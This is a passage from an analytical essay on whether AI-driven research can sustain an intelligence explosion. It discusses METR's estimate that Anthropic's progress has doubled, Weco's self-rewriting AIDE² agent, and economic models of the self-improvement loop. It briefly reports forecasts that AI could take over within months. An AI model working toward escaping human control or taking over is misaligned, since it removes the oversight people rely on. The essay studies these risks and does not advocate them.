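A flattening curve of capability against compute is therefore weak evidence for Naam's conclusion, and an exponential curve of task length is equally weak evidence against it. Anyone who believes ECI points are becoming more valuable has to show that each one now raises research effort by more than earlier points did. Researchers can measure that directly, for example by comparing how much work teams complete with successive models, and the result wouldn't depend on the choice of capability scale. The compute needed for a given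 improvement doesn't depend on the scale either. A company needs about 8.6 times the effective compute to gain 14 more points, whatever those points are worth.

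## Has AI progress already sped up?

In September, Naam wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He argued that the self-improvement loop was too weak and that AI companies needed more powerful AI just to keep up their pace. In November he added that OpenAI's internal task horizon had grown much more slowly since June than forecasts of an explosion implied. The best evidence against him is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, between the two essays. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

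### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

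The part of the estimate that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At the earlier rate, a year's worth of recent gains would have taken nearly two years.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models, which METR could place on the same timeline as public ones by using the date on which most employees got access. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old rate. The newer internal models lie on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more likely. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card for a Claude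 Haiku model.

METR gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the increase, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is another case where the size of an acceleration measured in index points can depend on the choice of scale.

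The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. But the comparison period was not slow for the industry. It begins in March 2024, close to the date Epoch AI gives for an earlier speed-up in the best ECI score.

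METR's overall judgment that the pace has about doubled also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most, though not all, of the team agreed with this judgment, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The claim covers only well-specified tasks. Even so, some speed-up seems more likely than not, and it is too large to dismiss as an effect of one unusual model.

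### Signs from public models

Epoch AI's index has since moved in the same direction. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR's assessment, and the model's record score on the index was above the earlier trend. Its five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the recent rate.

A single record is weak evidence of a faster trend, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and some are unusually large. When Mythos Preview raised the same question in the spring, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the model might belong to a new, larger tier, in which case progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. Outsiders had no reliable compute figures to check this, but METR did, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

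An industry's total revenue can grow faster even when no company in it does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total could speed up without either company growing faster, because Anthropic's share of it was increasing.

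METR's update of 20 November gives Naam some support. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models and found rapid improvement, which Newsroom America describes as a continuing exponential on tasks that a computer can check. A continuing exponential is not a further acceleration. But METR's tests could miss an acceleration because the best models have nearly exhausted them. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Neither the update nor Anthropic's assessment shows how fast the models' judgment, which is still weaker than their coding, is improving.

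### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though this estimate is subjective and has substantial uncertainty. Other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

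Employees who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a twelvefold gain for individuals would not contradict a doubling for the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

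Cotra divides the sources of AI capability into training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experimental compute. If these matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive to work two to three times as fast.

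This would be enough only at the start. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the gain from AI has to keep growing for the new pace to last. Cotra thinks the necessary gain would be perhaps tenfold after several months of faster progress. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. The difference between the two guesses suggests that no one knows much about this step.

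In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

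The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

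### Anthropic's automation levels

In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. To measure AI's share of research, the company adopted a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of self-driving cars. At level 0, AI plays no part, and the middle levels run from assistance to collaboration. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, and at level 5 it works entirely by itself.

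By August, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how Anthropic estimated these shares in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. One Claude model then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and another rated the level of AI involvement.

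The rise is striking, but the share of tasks doesn't measure the share of progress. A list of tasks from July includes work that people may have taken on only because Claude made it easy. METR's July note makes the same point about code: AI might speed people up more than 20-fold on code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth at most a fifth as much as ordinary code. Claude's judgments of its own work may also be too lenient.

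The work that Claude leads also cannot explain a doubled pace by itself. If that work made up 26 percent of everyone's time and Claude finished it instantly, the other 74 percent would still take just as long, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from work that people and AI share. That fits METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

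### Why a doubled pace does not show a self-sustaining loop

A one-time jump in research productivity speeds up progress immediately, but the pace then falls again unless the self-improvement loop adds enough research effort. A measurement taken soon after the jump could not show whether the speedup was temporary or the start of an intelligence explosion.

The table shows this calculation for the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In every row, a one-time rise in productivity has just doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, compared with what people and chips would achieve without AI. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, that the loop's strength stays constant, and that β, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5.

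| Loop strength | Pace after one year if staff and chips keep growing | After two years | Pace after one year if staff and chips stop growing | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 4.9 | 30 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

If staff and chips stop growing, the pace falls in every row except the last. But companies are still hiring and buying chips, and with that growth a loop of 0.5 can hold a doubled pace indefinitely. A loop of 0.8 can make progress accelerate for years, until the pace levels off at five times the original. So further acceleration at Anthropic would not refute Naam's claim that the loop cannot sustain itself.

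METR's figures could refute Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak. A loop of 0.1 to 0.2 eventually speeds up algorithmic progress by only 11 to 25 percent, and METR's figures suggest a larger increase, if the new pace lasts. In one of Cotra's cases, compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress has doubled and compute still supplies the same amount, algorithms now supply 1.5 units instead of 0.5. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra unit, or 0.8. When growth is steady, the strength of the loop equals AI's share of algorithmic progress, which here would be 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53. This is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from quite different evidence. The estimate is rough, because it takes METR's guess at face value and assumes that the pace has settled, which nobody knows yet.

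One more measurement would not be enough to tell the first three rows of the table apart. Their predicted paces after a year are 1.6, 2.0 and 2.7, all within METR's current uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. Three or four measurements, taken yearly or half-yearly, could show whether the increases are shrinking. With a loop of 0.8, the pace rises by 34 percent in the first year and 24 percent in the second, while with a loop of 1.2 it rises by 145 percent and then by more than 500 percent. Real companies could not speed up that much, since each model takes time to train, but a loop clearly above 1 should become obvious fairly soon.

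Such a series would have to include the growth of staff, experimental compute and training compute, so that analysts could subtract their effects. It would also have to track how much each new model adds to researchers' productivity, to show whether the loop is getting stronger. The tasks would need to be hard enough that the best models can't complete them all. Counts of discoveries would be a useful check because they don't depend on the scale of a benchmark index. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of this kind in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for METR in August.

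A slowdown in chip supply would provide the best evidence of how strongly AI speeds up its own progress. If Anthropic's compute and headcount grew more slowly for a year but its models kept improving at the doubled pace, it would be hard to argue that the self-improvement loop is weak.

### What Anthropic kept back

Outsiders cannot yet build such a series, because Anthropic withheld much of the information they would need. The company was allowed to redact anything non-public, and METR was allowed to disclose any redactions. According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

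These gaps affect Naam's argument directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, the diminishing returns Naam relies on are not yet strong enough to stop the pace from rising. But METR itself says that readers have to depend on its judgment more than would be ideal.

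Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He wants AI companies to compete in a transparency "race to the top" by publishing enough for the public to judge for itself what is happening in AI. He thinks OpenAI has set the standard with its internal data, Google is beginning to follow, and Anthropic should be next.

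Naam has the better case where the redactions concern rates of progress. A rival could learn a lot from a description of a new training method, but much less from the fact that algorithmic efficiency rose by a certain factor in a year. Yet that figure would be the most useful one for determining how strong the self-improvement loop is. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would then have better evidence, but the public might not.

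METR also planned to check how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion. The company's own September data on compute cover a single week in July.

### Doubts about the source

Salvaggio says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and describes its assessment as "commissioned by Anthropic". He also notes that the assessment came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, for which the company sought a $1.4 trillion valuation.

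"Commissioned" is misleading if it suggests payment, because METR says it took none. It accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, and says it kept control of its methods and conclusions. But METR depends on the companies it studies. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says on its website that they have provided access and tokens. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

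The listing gave Anthropic a reason to welcome a finding of fast progress, but the company's behaviour only partly fits that motive. In August it gave the public a more cautious account than its private estimate supported, and it then removed much of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

Salvaggio's objection to the benchmarks is stronger. Developers test models on the same kind of checkable questions they train them on, so the gains may not carry over to the rest of research. He cites an experiment that gave agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the machinery for an experiment but failed badly at the rest. They responded poorly to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that were clearly not working.

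This makes it less likely that Anthropic's speed-up extends equally to every part of research, but it is consistent with METR's claim, which was limited to well-specified tasks. If work that is hard to automate takes up a growing share of the time, the pace should level off, as it would with a loop below 1.

### From delegation to explosion

Narayanan wrote about Anthropic's automation data in September, before METR's assessment. In his chain of steps from delegating tasks to an intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement comes between faster progress and the explosion, and he uses the term for something closer to a closed loop that runs without people. The automation data concern the early steps. METR's finding, if correct, would show that the chain has reached faster progress, a later step.

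He doubted that link because individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas. He thinks it is probably too early to know whether this will hurt AI companies. METR's estimate is some evidence that this has not yet hurt Anthropic, since the estimate measures the models the research produced and not just how busy the researchers were.

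Narayanan also expects that automating every task would not produce a sudden change. He argues that people can hand an AI anything they understand well enough to specify, but they will still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people places to keep control. His prediction would be wrong if Anthropic's share of fully autonomous work rose from zero and progress sped up sharply as it did.

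Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of growth in a new index is weak evidence for predicting a date.

METR's assessment also changed the views of people who had not expected its result. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Patel cites it as evidence for his own shorter forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines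 dramatically and that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because he thought the companies' earlier statements had suggested the same thing. He puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He notes that when progress is exponential, a small change in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift the date of an event.

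## Would fully automated research overturn the argument?

All of Naam's evidence comes from a time when people still choose the research questions, judge the results and rescue agents that get stuck. Many who expect an intelligence explosion accept this evidence but doubt that it applies once AI does all the research. The number of researchers could then grow without any hiring, and no work would have to wait for a person.

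Naam argued about this on X in July 2026, before he wrote his essays. He cited an experiment in which AI agents improved their own scaffold, the code around a model that controls how it searches, remembers and checks its work. He read the results as a power law with diminishing returns. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that the experiment tested only one part of an AI system and used models weaker than human researchers. Naam partly agreed.

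### An agent that rewrote its own code

The description fits AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. According to Noqta (2026), it was published on 14 July, and Weco called it the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system operates.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a way to score it, then edits the program until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and runs the new version on a set of engineering tasks. It keeps the new version only if that version beats the best one so far on data that the research agent never sees. Because the budget stays the same, a version that scores higher does more research per dollar.

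The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days. Seven set a new record, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and together they raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final version divided its attempts among five strategies, whereas the original always refined its current best solution. It also gave the model short summaries instead of the full search history, which made prompts about one-fiftieth as long on two benchmarks.

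The first two records took six attempts and the other five took 79, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But records become rarer in any search, even if good ideas are no harder to find. If every version were a random draw from the same pool, the hundredth would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far. The expected number of new records in 99 rewrites would be:

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

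Weco's three complete runs produced seven, two and four records, an average of 4.3. Luck in the grading could produce about as many without any real improvement, so the count is weak evidence of progress. Four outside benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites provide better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, so it is unclear how much the later records added.

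### What the experiment left out

Davidson was right on both counts. Weco improved only the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote it throughout, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash powered every agent under test. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that rewriting a scaffold has strictly diminishing returns if quality has an upper limit and the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. The agent avoids diminishing returns only if that set keeps growing. A better model would presumably enlarge the set, so both sides should expect the gains to fade in an experiment with fixed models.

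The main run also never used the improved agents to propose rewrites. Weco's human-built agent proposed them all, so the run shows how fast one unchanging researcher runs out of improvements. In the economists' model, this is evidence about the return to research, but not about whether a better AI makes a better researcher.

Weco tested that separately, in what Srikanth and colleagues call an "ignition test". They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps and the human-built one in about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because there were so few runs. Both averages are close to the original run's 0.778, so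 the agents may have been nearing the limit of what a better scaffold could get out of Gemini 3 Flash.

### The last human task

Amdahl's law limits how much parallel agents can speed up a project. It also gives a reason to distrust measurements made while research is only partly automated. If every research task is necessary, the tasks that people still do limit its overall speed, just as sequential steps would.

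The table uses an AI that is 1,000 times as fast as a person at the tasks it can do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Speed of research | Gain in speed if the AI becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.05% |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 0.4% |
| 99% | 91 times | 5% |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 100% |

The feedback loop depends on how strongly research responds to better AI, which is shown in the last column. The response stays close to zero while people do even a tenth of the work, then jumps when AI does all of it. Someone who measured the response at 90 percent automation would conclude that faster AI hardly speeds up research.

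In real research, people can drop a slow task or find a substitute for it, so the change would be more gradual than in the table. Some of the slow steps are not human work, which is a bigger problem for people who expect an explosion. If 1 percent of the original time went on waiting for training runs, research would still be in the third row after an AI replaced every person.

### How automation changes the formula

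Full automation would raise s, the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues use this share to estimate one term of the loop strength:

response of research effort to capability = g × s

One ECI point is equivalent to g in additional inference compute, where g is about 0.15 to 0.3. The product has to exceed 0.154 for the loop to sustain itself. The next table is simple arithmetic with these values, not a forecast by the economists.

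| Share of research spending on running AI, s | Loop strength if g = 0.15 | Loop strength if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.95 |

If g is 0.3, the loop sustains itself once s passes about 51 percent. If g is 0.15, the loop never sustains itself, even when the whole budget goes to AI.

Replacing every human researcher would not bring s to 100 percent, because experiments also cost money. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on salaries, a tenth on running AI and the rest on experiments. If it dismissed its researchers and spent their salaries on running more AI, s would rise from 10 to 43 percent. With g at 0.3, the loop strength would rise from 0.2 to 0.85, still below the threshold. If the company had already been spending 30 percent on running AI, s would reach 63 percent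 and the loop strength would be about 1.2, which is above the threshold. By Naam's own kind of calculation, automation can therefore overturn his conclusion, but only in part of the plausible range.

The table may understate the strength of the loop because it leaves out the additional AI researchers that a company could run on the same chips if its algorithms reduced the compute needed for inference. If that compute fell at the same rate as the compute needed for training, the values of s at which the loop sustains itself would fall to 34 percent for g = 0.3 and 51 percent for g = 0.15.

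The estimate of g also treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. If research needs an insight the weaker model would never have, a better model is worth far more than g implies. Two of the economists, writing for METR, regard the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the model, and full automation would take that effect well outside the range researchers have measured.

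### When thinking becomes cheap and experiments do not

The share s would not stay fixed either. If AI labour became a thousand times as plentiful while the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, an additional hour of AI labour would be worth less. The size of the drop depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

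In the next table, AI labour and experimental compute start with equal weight in research, and AI labour is then multiplied by 1,000. The resulting weight of AI labour replaces s.

| σ | Speed of research | Weight of AI labour afterwards | Loop strength if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 15% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 32 times | 50% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 266 times | 97% | 1.89 |

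Automating research strengthens the self-improvement loop if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, is above 1, and weakens it if σ is below 1. When σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could at most double the pace of research, because the supply of chips would limit them all. When σ is 2, the same growth in AI labour nearly eliminates that bottleneck.

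Whitfill and Wu's 2025 estimates fell on both sides of this line. When they used total research compute, they estimated that labour and compute were good substitutes. When they instead accounted for the growing size of frontier models, which means that a realistic experiment needs more compute each year, they estimated that the two hardly substituted for each other. They could not tell which estimate was right.

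People who expect a software explosion can answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes a thousand times as efficient, the same chips can train a thousand times as many models of a given quality. This helps with questions that researchers can settle on models of a fixed size. It helps much less with methods that must be tested on the newest and largest model, because that model uses all the compute the company can spare, however efficient the algorithms are.

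*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* asks how much AI progress would speed up if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it, and notes that experts disagree wildly. A company could narrow the disagreement by giving similar teams the same agents but different numbers of chips. If a team with a tenth of the compute progressed half as fast, compute would have a weight of about 0.3 in research, leaving plenty of room for AI labour to speed up progress. Repeating the test with many more agents per team would show whether the weight of compute rises as AI labour becomes more abundant.

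A chip shortage would also create an incentive to make more chips. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but could earn $20 or even $200 an hour by doing a knowledge worker's job. Returns that high would lead investors to put trillions of dollars into chip production. That would relieve the bottleneck, but too slowly to support a forecast of superintelligence within months.

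### Years of progress in one

Forethought expects the bottlenecks to be weaker than Naam does. It finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so the return to research is probably above 1. In its model, the first systems that can fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed supply of chips. In a 2025 follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large such an explosion would be. They gave it about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same period.

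It is possible to translate these forecasts into algorithmic efficiency. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, three years of progress is 42 points. With 6.5 points for each e-fold gain in effective compute and no growth in training compute, the necessary gain in algorithmic efficiency is:

e^(42/6.5) ≈ 640-fold

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms normally improve threefold a year. At that rate, the gain required by the first forecast would take almost six years, and the roughly two-billionfold gain required for ten years of progress would take nearly twenty. The first forecast therefore requires algorithms to improve, for a year, six times as fast as they have been, without additional chips for training. That is a large speed-up, but AI companies would be increasing research labour by much more than sixfold.

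*AI 2027* is more extreme. According to Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, *AI 2027* forecasts that the full automation of coding will lead within a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. At one stage in the scenario, hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress 50-fold, even with a compute bottleneck limiting the gain. That is well above the roughly 20-fold pace needed to fit ten years of progress into one, an outcome that Davidson and Houlden consider unlikely.

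The main objection to Naam also applies to these forecasts, because Forethought estimated the return to research from the history of human research, as Naam did. If that history is a poor guide to automated research, it supports Forethought's confidence in an acceleration no better than it supports Naam's doubts. AI researchers might get more out of each doubling of effort than people did, or they might think too much alike and get less. Davidson's objection therefore makes Naam's figure less certain, but it doesn't make an explosion more likely.

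### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel bases his case for a sudden leap on AI's achievements in mathematics, so it does not depend on estimates like these. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now thinks AI could match the best experts in every field as early as next year.

Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He argues that this weakness matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they valued the invention of group theory more than the answer to any single puzzle. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use it without knowing why it works. The strengths AI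 has shown in mathematics, enormous persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, would therefore be even more useful in AI research.

Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Agents that tried every promising combination of known ideas might find many such inventions.

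The contrast between the aims of the two fields is persuasive. Deep learning has advanced for years with little theory, and a company does not care whether a useful method is elegant. However, the transformer supports a weaker conclusion than Patel draws from it. Agents could quickly use up the inventions that people could have made but overlooked, and progress would then depend on how fast new ingredients appeared. Patel's argument requires that the discoveries themselves make possible enough further combinations to keep the search going.

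Checking a proof also costs far less than checking a training method. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is a real advance, and testing each idea takes a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run. Finding one advance then costs as much as ten frontier runs, or $1 billion if each run costs $100 million. Anthropic spends about $10 billion on compute every quarter, so it could afford several such searches. If only one idea in a million is an advance, the search costs $100 billion, which no company could pay. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore holds only if good ideas are fairly common or agents are good at guessing which ideas to test.

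Lambert doubts that agents will learn to guess well enough. He argues that an intelligence explosion needs a closed loop, in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last, and that the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions. In what he calls "lossy self-improvement", AI becomes central to AI development, but more agents and more compute bring more repetition and waste. He thinks that in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

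Lambert's first reason is that the research agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but people don't always find a more accurate model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures. In post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a product, Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty is in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things.

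AIDE² is some evidence against Lambert's argument. It was also graded by a single number, yet its gains carried over to outside benchmarks, including one in an unfamiliar subject. But each of those benchmarks also had a clear score, and none required an agent to decide which of several conflicting measures mattered more. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is early evidence against Lambert's forecast of linear progress, though he could still be right if that pace levels off.

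He supports his forecast with an older idea, the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Part of the evidence for this idea is that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI, because patent counts depend on law and business habits as well as invention, and people in 1900 had no machines that could do research for them.

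### A spurt that ends

An automated loop might accelerate for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues consider this likely because elasticities change, and they say even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

A spurt would be enough to make some of the most dramatic forecasts come true. Suppose full automation shortens the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency to two months and gives the loop a strength of 1.4, and that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings take less than twelve months and add about 45 ECI points, which would take more than three years at the recent pace.

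If the easy ideas then run out and the loop strength drops to 0.2, progress slows at once, but algorithms improve another 32-fold over about six months before the pace returns to its level just after automation. The whole episode lasts about a year and a half. The loop would have allowed nearly five years' worth of progress during the spurt, even though it was too weak to sustain itself before and is too weak again afterward.

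The example ignores the time it takes to build a model, and its tenth doubling takes only 17 days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that any period of faster-than-exponential progress will end when companies can no longer shorten the time between generations of AI. A company that needs a month to train and test each model would reach that limit about halfway through the ten doublings. It could keep improving scaffolds and inference in the meantime, but AIDE² seemed to be running out of improvements to make in those parts of the system.

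Naam's conclusion is about whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself, so a temporary burst of rapid progress would not strictly refute it. Such a burst would, however, refute his expectation that no sudden jump is coming soon. While it lasted, people would have to cope with much the same difficulties as in a permanent explosion.

### Skills that a data centre cannot practise

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that most economically valuable work requires. The loop could continue if better algorithms greatly improved the skills used to find still better ones, even if they did little for other skills. If narrow skill rose in proportion to algorithmic efficiency but broad skill had an elasticity of 0.1, for example, a thousandfold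 gain in efficiency would make AI 1,000 times as good at optimising algorithms but only twice as good at broader work.

Reed argues for this outcome on the grounds that AI models become good at what they can practise. They learned to code quickly because code is text and the internet held a vast amount of it. For most other jobs, the internet holds only descriptions of the work and advice on how to do it. A model that has read every strategy guide for a board game has learned to write good advice, but not necessarily to win.

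Reed rejects the reply that better algorithms would let AI learn from far less data, because efficiency does not help when the relevant data does not exist. Simulations would not supply it either, because automated researchers cannot tell whether a simulation teaches a skill they do not yet understand. In business or politics, the result also depends on what millions of other people will choose, and that information does not exist until they choose. An isolated AI would keep improving on its own tests without getting much better at the skills they are meant to measure. Reed names this outcome after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He concludes that superintelligence would have to come through the slow and expensive use of AI across the economy.

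Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that good learning algorithms are general. The algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go, and the transformer, developed for text, also worked for sound and images. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory. If AI invented a way to learn from very few examples inside a data centre, the method would very probably work outside too, and the AI could check it on some real tasks. Forethought accepts that data limits would slow an explosion.

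These examples show that a method can move to a new field, but in each case the learner still had to practise there. The chess program learned Go by playing Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner, and transformers had to train on images before they could handle them. So Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about how long the delay would be. Reed's bottleneck would be minor if a system could learn a trade in a week of real work, but decisive if it needed thousands of company-years of experience. Nobody has built the learning algorithm in question, so the delay can't yet be measured.

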